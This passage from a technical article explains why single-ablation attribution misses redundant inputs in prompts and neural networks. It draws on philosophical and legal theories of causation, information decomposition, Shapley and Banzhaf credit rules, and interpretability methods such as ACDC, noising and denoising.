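Single removals do not reveal that term. If the prompt also had a passage D about the weather in Linz, A and D would both score zero, and only a second removal would distinguish them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves a stronger result. A perfectly dormant backup component can match an irrelevant one in its activation, in the output's sensitivity to it and in its leave-one-out effect, so no score computed from those three quantities can distinguish them.

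In real networks, the missing terms can be as large as the measured effects. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ablated growing groups of neurons in small image classifiers because ablating single neurons often had almost no effect. Removing a group often reduced accuracy more than expected from the single removals. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating the heads that supply the right name in GPT-2 small together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

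### Bounds under diminishing returns

Leave-one-out effects do give a guarantee if the inputs have diminishing returns, which means that an input never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Then, for every set $S$ that does not contain $i$,

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) \;\le\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\le\; v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset).$$

The leave-one-out effect is the smallest effect the input has in any context, and the add-one-in effect is the largest. For any set $T$ it also follows that

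$$\sum_{i \in T} \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\big] \;\le\; v(N) - v(N \setminus T).$$

This follows from removing the members of $T$ one at a time. The effect of the first removal is exactly that member's leave-one-out effect. Each later removal is from a smaller set, where the member contributes at least as much as it did in the full set. The joint effect is therefore at least the sum of the single effects.

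When inputs have diminishing returns, a large leave-one-out effect is strong evidence that an input matters, because the input contributes at least that much whichever other inputs are present. An effect of zero shows only that the input contributes at least zero, so it may still matter when other inputs are absent. When inputs have increasing returns, as in AND, the leave-one-out effect is instead the most that an input can contribute.

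Neither condition holds for the bridge prompt, where A matters only when C is present without B. A's effect is largest when only some of the other inputs are present, so the easily measured effects with all or none of them present do not bound it. The same is true of threshold rules with spare inputs when $k > 1$.

Networks can also violate the weaker assumption that removing more components does more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the naming task, and the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names fell by 3.68. Ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit reduced it by more. Once those 26 are gone, the remaining heads on balance raise the wrong name's logit relative to the right one's, so removing them too reverses part of the drop.

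### The output scale can create or remove an interaction

The log-odds of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other outcomes. Suppose the log-odds starts at 0 and two inputs each add 3. The inputs do not interact on this scale, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 3, and these sum to the total effect of 6.

When the same runs are measured in probabilities, the log-odds of 0, 3 and 6 become 0.500, 0.953 and 0.998. Removing either input lowers the probability by about 0.045, while removing both lowers it by about 0.50. The two scores add up to only 18% of the joint effect, so the inputs are redundant by the definition in terms of joint effects. Their pair dividend is $0.998 - 2 \times 0.953 + 0.500 \approx -0.41$.

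If the starting log-odds are $-6$ instead of 0, the probabilities are 0.002, 0.047 and 0.500. Each input now scores 0.45 out of a total of 0.50, so the scores add up to far more than the total and the inputs appear to depend on each other, even though only the starting point has changed.

The curvature of the probability scale explains both results. When a score is a function $g$ of the sum of two contributions, the pair's dividend equals the product of the contributions times the average second derivative of $g$ over the range they cover. Probability as a function of log-odds curves upwards below 0 and flattens above it. In the first example, the average second derivative is about $-0.045$, so the dividend is $3 \times 3 \times (-0.045) \approx -0.41$.

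Liu and colleagues score responses with log-probabilities, which behave partly like log-odds and partly like probabilities. For a very improbable token, they change almost one for one with the log-odds. Near certainty they flatten as probabilities do, so in the first example each input would score 0.046 out of 0.69.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for a network component and everything that bypasses it. The interaction between the two is at most the product of the change in the component's output, the change in the bypass, and the largest curvature of the later computation. The interaction is zero if the later computation only adds the two changes. They tested this by ranking attention heads by noising and by denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a normal run, which corresponds to leaving one input out. Denoising puts a normal activation into a corrupted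 run, which corresponds to adding one in.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 for GPT-2 small on a verb-agreement task, where the normal and corrupted prompts differ by one word. On the naming task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.51, and it fell to 0.15 with GPT-2 medium. The near-perfect agreement therefore depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked 129 small networks that a compiler had built from known programs, and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. An attribution method can therefore do well on a benchmark of compiled networks without having to handle interaction.

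Rescaling cannot remove every interaction. If removing one input leaves the output exactly unchanged, its leave-one-out effect is 0 on any scale, so the inputs to an exact OR remain redundant however an experimenter scores the output. Rescaling may remove the redundancy in an approximate OR. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer are $-10$ with neither of two copies in the prompt, 10 with one and 30 with both. The answer is almost always wrong without the copies and almost always right with one or both, so the probability of a right answer is very close to an OR of the two inputs. In log-odds, the inputs are additive, and each has a leave-one-out effect of 20.

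*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) gives the corresponding result for AND. It describes the gate as the limit of a model in which two inputs contribute additively to the log-odds and the threshold becomes sharper. As the threshold sharpens, interaction on the log-odds scale stays at zero, while one common measure of synergy rises from 0.04 to 0.50 bits. If random errors sometimes flip the gate's output, the log-odds are no longer additive.

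The choice of scale therefore depends on the question. Probabilities are the right scale for measuring whether a user would still get the right answer after a deletion, and on that scale the second copy adds almost nothing. To test whether the model processed the second copy at all, log-odds are more useful because the copy's effect may still be visible there.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

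Information theory describes the same distinctions in terms of what the inputs reveal about a target. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For two sources, *partial information decomposition* divides the joint information into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}.$$

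Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Removing $X_1$ therefore removes its unique information and the synergistic information. The redundant information is still available from $X_2$, just as the bridge question can still be answered without A.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, extend this to any number of sources. A piece of information depends critically on a source if there is no way to obtain it without that source. They show that removing source $j$ costs exactly the information that depends critically on it:

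$$I(X;Y) - I(X_{-j};Y) = I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}),$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other sources. The equality holds under every way of defining the individual pieces, provided that the pieces available from any group of sources add up to that group's mutual information.

In the bridge prompt, the answer is available from A and C together or from B and C together. C is in both combinations, so the answer depends critically only on C. This matches the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and 1 for A, B and C.

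The sum of the leave-one-out losses over all sources counts each piece of information once for every source whose removal would lose it. Information that remains available whichever single source is removed is therefore not counted. For example, the sum is zero when three sources are all copies of the target, and it is three times the joint information when the sources are three random bits and the target is their parity.

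Gutknecht and colleagues also construct a system in which the two errors cancel. The first of the target's two bits is the parity of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the second appears identically in $X_3$ and $X_4$. Removing each source in turn loses 1, 1, 0 and 0 bits, which sum to the correct total of 2. This average makes it look as if every source carried separate information, although none of them does.

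However, mutual information is an average over cases, while a leave-one-out effect concerns one case. For an AND gate whose inputs are on or off at random, each input alone provides 0.31 bits about the output, and the two together provide 0.81. An OR gate gives the same numbers because it is an AND gate with on and off swapped. Yet when both inputs are on, the leave-one-out effect of each input is 1 for AND and 0 for OR.

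*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) proves that, under its definitions, redundant information is zero whenever an intervention sets the sources independently of each other. The OR gate then has 0.31 bits of unique information for each input, 0.19 bits of synergy and no redundancy, although either input alone can still turn the output on. Redundancy in this framework describes overlap in the information the sources carry, whereas ablation tests whether one input can replace another in the mechanism.

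The equality of Gutknecht and colleagues gives the loss for an ideal reader, who makes the best possible use of whatever information remains. A trained network has fixed weights, so it may be unable to use a copy that an ideal reader could. Gutknecht and colleagues set single neurons to zero in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The information that depended critically on a neuron had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the resulting loss of accuracy.

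They then trained further networks while silencing one random neuron of a layer at each step. In these networks, removing a neuron from that layer reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary ones. Overall accuracy was almost the same, but training had reduced the leave-one-out effects by spreading the information over more neurons.

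## How much credit a redundant cause should get

Courts usually decide whether an act caused an injury by asking whether the injury would have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, says this *but-for test* is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases and traces the idea to David Hume. When an output is simply right or wrong, an input passes the but-for test if its leave-one-out effect is 1 and fails if the effect is 0. In the bridge prompt, passage C passes, while A and B fail.

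The philosopher David Lewis built the best-known modern theory of causation on a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his 1973 account in two steps. An event $e$ causally depends on an event $c$ if both happened and $e$ would not have happened without $c$. An event $c$ causes $e$ if a chain of events leads from $c$ to $e$, each depending on the one before. Dependence is therefore sufficient for causation but not necessary, because $c$ can cause $e$ through a chain even if $e$ would have happened without $c$.

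### Overdetermination and preemption

Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have started the fire. This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more active causes are each sufficient for an effect. The fire would still have started if only the match or only the lightning had been absent, so neither passes the but-for test.

In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle stood. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw fails the but-for test, although nearly everyone would say that she, not Billy, broke the bottle.

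Lewis thought that symmetrical overdetermination was a poor test of a theory, because people have no clear judgement about it. Preemption is harder to dismiss. His chains of dependence handle one version, in which two assassins take aim at a dictator and the second lowers his gun when he sees the first pull her trigger. Once her bullet is in the air, the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on her taking aim. No such chain connects Suzy's throw to the shattering, because Billy's rock is on its way throughout, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight.

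In a theory published in 2000, Lewis considered small alterations to an event instead of its removal. One event influences another if changing when or how the first happens changes whether, when or how the second happens. If Suzy throws a lighter rock, the bottle shatters differently, but a lighter rock from Billy makes no difference. The corresponding experiment on a prompt would be to edit a passage instead of deleting it, for example by changing the engineer's name in A and leaving B unchanged. But the theory counts too many things as causes. If December rain delays a forest fire from January to February, the rain influences the fire, yet few people would call it a cause.

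Inputs and outputs are not always enough to tell overdetermination from preemption. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) describes a private who charges after a general and a major both order him to. In one model, either order is enough, and both are causes. In another, the general's order blocks the major's from taking effect, and only the general's is a cause. The private charges under exactly the same combinations of orders in both models, so they have the same value function $v(S)$. No credit rule that uses only $v(S)$ can distinguish them, however many subsets an experimenter tests.

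### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", for cases like the forest fire. As *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) quotes it, a condition was a cause if it was necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result. A condition passes the test if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together guarantee the result, and the rest of the set would not guarantee the result without it.

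In the bridge prompt, A and C together guarantee the right answer and C alone does not, so A is a cause. B is a cause for the same reason, because B and C together also guarantee the right answer. C is a cause because neither pair is sufficient without it. A passage D about the weather in Linz is not a cause, because any sufficient set that contains D is still sufficient without it.

If adding passages never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the NESS test reduces to a search through the table of $v(S)$. An input is a cause if adding it to at least one set of the other inputs changes the output from 0 to 1. The but-for test checks only the set of all the other inputs.

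Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". In an example from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea. Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can take effect. The poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it seem sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone does not, so Claire's act qualifies as a cause. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because Pamela dies whether or not she is still alive at that point.

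*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* points to a second part of Wright's account, in which causation runs through a sequence of steps that each pass the test. This helps with the tea if "the poison takes effect" is a separate step, because that step never happened and so no sequence leads through it from Claire to the death. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) combines six formal definitions of sufficiency with two readings of necessity, which gives twelve definitions of causation. Beckers argues that one of them is better than the rest, but the range shows how much the short version of the test leaves open.

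### Dependence under a permitted contingency

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead define causes using a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from earlier ones. An outcome that does not depend on a cause in the actual situation may still depend on it under a contingency, meaning a change to some of the other variables. For example, the fire depends on the match under the contingency that lightning does not strike.

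If every contingency were permitted, Billy's throw would be a cause too, because the shattering depends on it when Suzy does not throw. The definition therefore restricts them. Divide the variables into a group $Z$, which includes the candidate $X$ and the path from it to the outcome, and a group $W$ of all the others. Let $x$ be the actual value of $X$. In the version that Halpern reviews, $X = x$ is a cause if it and the outcome both occurred and if there are an alternative value $x'$ and a setting $w$ of $W$ such that:

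- with $X$ set to $x'$ and $W$ set to $w$, the outcome does not occur;
- with $X$ kept at $x$, the outcome occurs when any part of $W$ takes its values from $w$, even if any variables in $Z$ go back to their actual values.

A cause may also be a combination of several variables, and then no smaller part of the combination may meet these conditions.

In the bridge prompt, A meets both conditions under the contingency that B is absent, because the answer is then wrong without A and right with it. The rock-throwing example needs a more detailed model. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's and Billy's throws play the same role and both are causes. Halpern therefore adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's throw meets the first condition under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, because the bottle then shatters if he throws and stays whole if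 he does not. It fails the second condition, which must hold even when "Billy's rock hits" is set back to its actual value, which is no. With no throw from Suzy and no hit from Billy, the bottle stays whole, so his throw is not a cause.

Halpern concludes that a model can identify the preempting cause only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which cause operated. A court, for example, can use the side on which a bullet entered the body. An experimenter studying a neural network can record which components were active, but one who only deletes passages and scores answers has no such variable.

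A later version, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), allows the other variables to be frozen only at their actual values. B was present, so A cannot be tested with B absent, and A is not a cause by itself. Ablating A and B together changes the answer, so the pair is the cause, and A and B are parts of it. This corresponds to their joint effect of 1. The paper acknowledges that people often call such parts causes in ordinary speech, and that no convincing argument shows any one definition to be the right one.

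Halpern also gives a case in which the equations are not enough. An assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Yet most people would not say that the antidote caused the survival. Halpern responds by ranking situations by how normal they are and excluding contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, or not comparable with it. He concedes that this gives the modeller a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking can make any claim of causation false. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue more broadly that the strategy counterfactual accounts use for overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results in other cases, including switches, where an event selects between two routes to the same result.

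### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions treat causation as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. If an input is a cause, its *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the input. If the input is not a cause, its degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining supporters could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a win by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1. In the bridge prompt, each of A and B becomes necessary once the other is removed, so both have a degree of 1/2, and C has a degree of 1.

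Responsibility measures how much redundancy protects an outcome. With three interchangeable copies, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the outcome survives the loss of any two. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to check fault tolerance in computer systems, where no component should have a high degree for an outcome. The degrees can sum to more than 1, so they are not shares of the outcome. The 11 voters' degrees sum to 11/6, and those in the bridge prompt sum to 2.

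The formula is partly a matter of choice. Halpern calls it naive and mentions $1/2^k$ as an alternative, which would give each of the 11 voters 1/32. The result also depends on what counts as one change. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes for the same candidate, the second voter is not a cause. If they may split their votes, the second has a degree of 1/2, because the first could split 4–4 and make the second decisive. Switching from deleting whole documents to deleting sentences can change the scores in a similar way.

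The degree of responsibility of Suzy's throw depends on whether the experimenter may suppose that Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock still misses, as it actually did. The degree is 1 if this is allowed, and 1/2 if it is excluded because Billy, who never misses, would then have hit. Network researchers face the same choice when they ablate a component that has a backup. Freezing the backup at its inactive value gives the component's direct effect, and letting the backup respond gives the total effect.

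### Necessary and sufficient in how many cases

Pearl's probabilities of causation apply these ideas to a population of cases. Let $X = 1$ mean that an input is present and $Y = 1$ that the answer is right. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the answers that the model would give with and without the input. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PN} &= P\big(Y(0) = 0 \mid X = 1,\, Y = 1\big),\\
\text{PS} &= P\big(Y(1) = 1 \mid X = 0,\, Y = 0\big),\\
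\text{PNS} &= P\big(Y(1) = 1,\, Y(0) = 0\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the proportion of cases in which removing the input would have made the answer wrong, among those where the input was present and the answer was right. *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) notes that lawsuits often depend on PN. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the proportion of cases in which adding the input would have made the answer right, among those where the input was absent and the answer was wrong. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the proportion of all cases in which the answer is right with the input and wrong without it.

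Suppose each passage of the bridge prompt is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others.

| Passage | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Now suppose that C is always present and that a search engine always retrieves A and B together or not at all. Removing A never changes a right answer, so its probability of necessity is 0. Adding A to a prompt that has neither copy always corrects the answer, so its probability of sufficiency is 1. The two probabilities differ because B is present when A is removed but absent when A is added.

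With a fixed model and no randomness, an experimenter can find these proportions by running every case both ways. If only success rates are available, the rates limit the answer without settling it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive sharp bounds for such situations. Their bounds on PNS, which *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates, include

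$$\max\{0,\; p_1 - p_0\} \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min\{p_1,\; 1 - p_0\},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the success rates with and without the input. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly with a passage and 60% without it, the passage makes the difference in 30% to 40% of cases. Any excess over 30% must be matched by cases in which the passage turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the passage never does that, PNS is exactly 30%.

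### Sharing the output between its causes

Cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the earnings of a group among its members, offers two other ways to give A and B some credit. An input's *Shapley value* is its marginal effect averaged over all orders in which inputs can be added. Its *Banzhaf value* is its marginal effect averaged over all subsets of the other inputs, equally weighted. Both are simple to write with the dividends $m(T)$:

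$$\text{Shapley}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}.$$

The leave-one-out effect is the same sum with no division.

The divisors follow from the definitions. When inputs arrive in a random order, the dividend of $T$ is added when its last member arrives, and each member is last with probability $1/|T|$. When every subset of the other inputs is equally likely, $i$ completes $T$ only if the remaining $|T|-1$ members are present, which happens with probability $1/2^{|T|-1}$.

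In the bridge prompt, the sets {A, C} and {B, C} each have a dividend of 1, and {A, B, C} has a dividend of $-1$. A belongs to one pair and the triple, so its Shapley value is $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$ and its Banzhaf value is $1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4$. C belongs to both pairs and the triple, so its Shapley value is $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3$ and its Banzhaf value is $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/4 = 3/4$.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
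|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The Banzhaf values equal the PNS values in the previous table. Both are the proportion of subsets of the other passages for which adding the passage changes the answer from wrong to right.

The Shapley values of all inputs sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ because the members of each set share its dividend equally. Adding the inputs in one fixed order also distributes exactly this total, but as Moehle and colleagues point out, the first of two identical inputs then gets all the credit and the second gets none. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence on an arbitrary order. Moehle and colleagues recommend Shapley values partly because they give identical inputs equal credit and still sum to the total.

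Banzhaf values need not sum to a fixed total, and they can rank situations differently from responsibility. If each vote for the winner is an input and six votes are needed to win, a vote in the 11–0 election is decisive for 252 of the 1,024 subsets of the other ten, so its Banzhaf value is about 0.25. In the 6–5 election, a supporter's vote is decisive only when the other five are all present, so its value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Each supporter's responsibility, by contrast, rises from 1/6 in the first election to 1 in the second. The rankings differ because responsibility measures how far the actual situation is from one in which the vote is decisive, while the Banzhaf value measures the share of possible situations in which it is decisive.

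### What happens when someone copies an input

Suppose the prompt contains only A and C, and the model needs both. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Adding B, a copy of A, gives the bridge prompt. A and B now get 1/6 each, so the total share for the information about the engineer falls from 1/2 to 1/3. C's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although C has not changed.

Now suppose that A and another passage D are each enough for the right answer. Each again has a Shapley value of 1/2. If someone then copies A, three passages are each enough, so each gets 1/3. A and its copy together get 2/3, more than A had alone, and D's share falls to 1/3.

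The same pattern continues with more copies. With $k$ copies of A in total, their combined share is

$$\frac{1}{k+1} \text{ if the model also needs C}, \qquad \frac{k}{k+1} \text{ if D is an alternative}.$$

In the first case, C makes the difference whenever at least one copy comes before it in the order, which is more likely when there are more copies. In the second case, the first passage in the order gets all the credit, and adding copies makes that passage more likely to be a copy.

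If a search company pays publishers by Shapley value, a publisher whose article competes with others can earn more by submitting it twice, while one whose article complements others would lose money by doing so. The company could treat all copies as a single input before calculating the shares, but it would have to recognise paraphrases as well as exact duplicates.

The Banzhaf value of an input A, by contrast, halves when A is duplicated, because the other copy is present in half of the subsets and adding A to those does nothing. The two copies together therefore have the same value that A had alone, whatever the other inputs do. With $k$ copies, the combined value is $k/2^{k-1}$ times the original, so three copies together have 3/4 of it. Duplicating an input that the outcome needs also lowers responsibility, from 1 for the original to 1/2 for each of the two copies.

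### Zero, a share, or full status

Suppose A and B are articles by different publishers, and a search company that already has B is deciding whether to renew its licence for A. A's leave-one-out effect of zero is the right number for this decision, because the answers will be just as good without A. Zero is also right when the question is whether the system has a single point of failure, or whether it relies on one passage for something no other passage provides. A score of this kind, such as the one by Sengupta and colleagues that gives exact duplicates zero, measures unique reliance. However, the fact that A and B each score zero does not justify cancelling both licences.

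Equal shares suit a company that has a fixed sum to distribute. Moehle and colleagues have similar uses in mind, such as setting bonuses and comparing the benefit of a data source with its price. Paying each publisher according to its leave-one-out effect would mean paying neither A nor B, although the answer needs one of them. If the articles contribute the same thing, there is no reason to pay one more than the other, and the payments have to add up to the available sum. Among the rules in the table of scores, only the Shapley value always meets both requirements. However, it also makes everyone's payment depend on the number of copies.

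Dividing credit would be a mistake if the statement about the engineer were false and an investigator had to find every article that could lead the model to repeat it. If a hundred articles repeat the claim, each might get a hundredth of the credit and fall below the investigator's threshold, even though each could produce the error on its own. Liability raises the same issue, because an arsonist should not escape responsibility just because lightning also struck the forest. The NESS test and the version of the Halpern-Pearl definition that Halpern reviews count each sufficient cause as a full cause. They do not rank causes by importance, and finding out which article the model actually used requires evidence from inside the model.

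### Mueller's argument about neural networks

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who study neural networks by ablation systematically miss redundant causes. These researchers usually ablate one component at a time and keep it if the output changes enough. Suppose two neurons each raise the activation of a third almost to the level that produces some behaviour, and the second neuron adds little once the first is active. Ablating either one has a small effect, so the search may discard both.

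The two neurons can have different functions. In Mueller's example, one detects geographical terms, the other detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts the names of countries. Their effects may be almost identical on a narrow set of questions but would differ on more varied prompts. Mueller expects such overlap to be common because each layer has many neurons acting at once, and because researchers can often prune networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without much loss of performance.

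Mueller also discusses preemption, which researchers have found in attention heads that take over when others fail. He writes that single ablations would find the main component and miss its backup. That is true only if the backup restores less than the full output. If the backup restored all of the output, ablating the main component would change nothing, just as the bottle would still break without Suzy's throw.

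He is also concerned that dependence does not always carry over from one step to the next. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them and survives because they ducked, but they would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a component in a network can strongly affect an intermediate component that matters but have little effect on the output, so a search based only on output changes would miss it.

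One objection Mueller considers is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. He replies that the missed components are unlikely to be a random sample. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablation would then miss those kinds more often. This is a good reason not to treat the loss as noise, although Mueller does not measure its size or show which kinds of information it affects.

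The other objection is that the philosophical examples concern events that either happen or do not, while effects in a network are continuous, so a redundant component might still have a small effect that researchers could detect. Mueller answers that a component that would otherwise have a large effect can have a small one because another component compensates. Researchers also commonly discard every component whose effect falls below a chosen threshold, which turns continuous effects back into a yes-or-no classification. Lowering the threshold would recover components with small effects, but it would also include more irrelevant ones and still miss any component whose effect is exactly zero.

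He does not recommend abandoning counterfactual methods, because an experimenter can rerun a network with almost any change. He recommends using more varied data, intervening on combinations of components, and activating components in prompts where they are normally inactive as well as ablating them where they are active. Activation would reveal the effect of either of two neurons that are each sufficient alone. It would still miss a component like passage A, which has no effect without C, unless the experimenter also chose prompts in which C is present and B is absent.

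Mueller cautions that when he wrote, nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had found preemption and had shown that overdetermination was possible and redundancy common. In simultaneous overdetermination, several components are active, and some subset of them would have produced the same effect as all of them. He suggests that components with similar functions often add to each other's effects, in which case ablating any one of them causes a measurable loss. Whether they do may depend on the output scale, because components that are additive in log-odds can still be redundant in their effect on accuracy.

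## Experiments that detect redundant inputs

Mueller recommends supplementing single ablations with other experiments, including activating components one at a time and intervening on combinations of them. Activating components one at a time takes about as much compute as ablating them one at a time. Intervening on combinations takes more, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of components. Every feasible experiment misses some kinds of redundancy, so an experimenter has to know which ones.

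### Removing and restoring single inputs

Noising means putting a corrupted activation into a normal run to check whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising means putting a normal activation into a corrupted run to check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Testing 20 components takes 20 patched runs with either method.

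Noising and denoising give different results when two components feed a third, and only the third connects to the output. If the third component needs both signals (AND), noising either of the first two breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If one signal is enough (OR), noising only one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the behaviour.

Their longer example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, whose activation in the normal run already reflects both words. Restoring a late component also restores the results of earlier computation, so a successful restoration does not show that the earlier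 components are irrelevant.

For the bridge prompt, the corresponding scores are the leave-one-out and add-one-in effects. Both are zero for A and B, because removing one copy leaves the other in place, and restoring one copy alone leaves out C. An experimenter who ran both tests would therefore wrongly conclude that A and B have no effect, as would one who ran only the leave-one-out test.

Restoration does work if the corrupted prompt contains C but neither A nor B. Adding either A or B then produces the right answer. If B were already in the prompt, restoring A would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts that differ in only a few respects, partly because this makes denoising more sensitive. To choose the right difference here, the experimenter must already suspect that A and B do the same job.

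### Why circuit searches lose a branch

Automated circuit searches go beyond single removals by keeping earlier removals in place. The ACDC algorithm, developed by Conmy and colleagues, treats a network as a graph whose edges carry signals between components. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted signal and calculates the increase in KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

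When two edges form an OR, ACDC keeps only the one it tests last. It tests the first edge while the second still works, finds almost no change and removes it. The second edge then has no substitute, so ACDC keeps it. With five interchangeable edges, it would likewise keep only the last one tested. Applied to the bridge prompt, the same procedure keeps B and C if it tests A before B, and A and C if it tests B first. Either pair is enough to produce the answer, but neither shows that a spare copy exists.

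Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting. They test later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and report one case where the order changed the result. On a task that involves completing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had found all 68. This is good evidence that the search avoids irrelevant edges, but not that it finds every redundant one.

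Gradient methods are faster but can miss every branch. They estimate the effect of replacing an activation $x_i$ with its corrupted value $\tilde x_i$ as

$$(\tilde x_i - x_i)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i},$$

where $L$ is the output score. The gradient measures how sensitive $L$ is to small changes while every other edge is active. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network in which two heads each output 1. The network adds their outputs to get $x$ and computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which gives 1 if either head is active. With both active, $x = 2$ and the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and so is the estimated effect of each head. ACDC finds one of the two heads because it tests the second after removing the first. The gradient method evaluates both at the same point and finds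 neither.

Starting from the corrupted run solves this for OR. In that run, $x = 0$ and the slope is 1, so each head gets an estimated effect of 1. For AND, the network computes $\max(0, x - 1)$, which has a slope of 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run, so only starting from the normal run gives the two heads nonzero estimated effects.

A third kind of search learns a mask that switches edges on or off, with a limit on how many it can keep. It also tends to keep only one branch of an OR, since a second branch counts toward the limit without bringing the output closer to the original. Which branch it keeps depends on the mask's starting values.

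### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe a circuit as a combination of gates, each made up of several edges into one component. An AND gate needs all its edges, and an OR gate needs any one of them. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately to a sum. Noising recovers complete AND gates, denoising recovers complete OR gates, and both recover complete ADDER gates.

These differences affect the two standard ways to evaluate a circuit. *Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's output. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. *Completeness*, as Chen and colleagues define it, measures how badly the model performs once the circuit is removed. The smallest circuit with the best completeness needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. A circuit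 can therefore be perfectly faithful while omitting all but one of the redundant edges from each OR gate.

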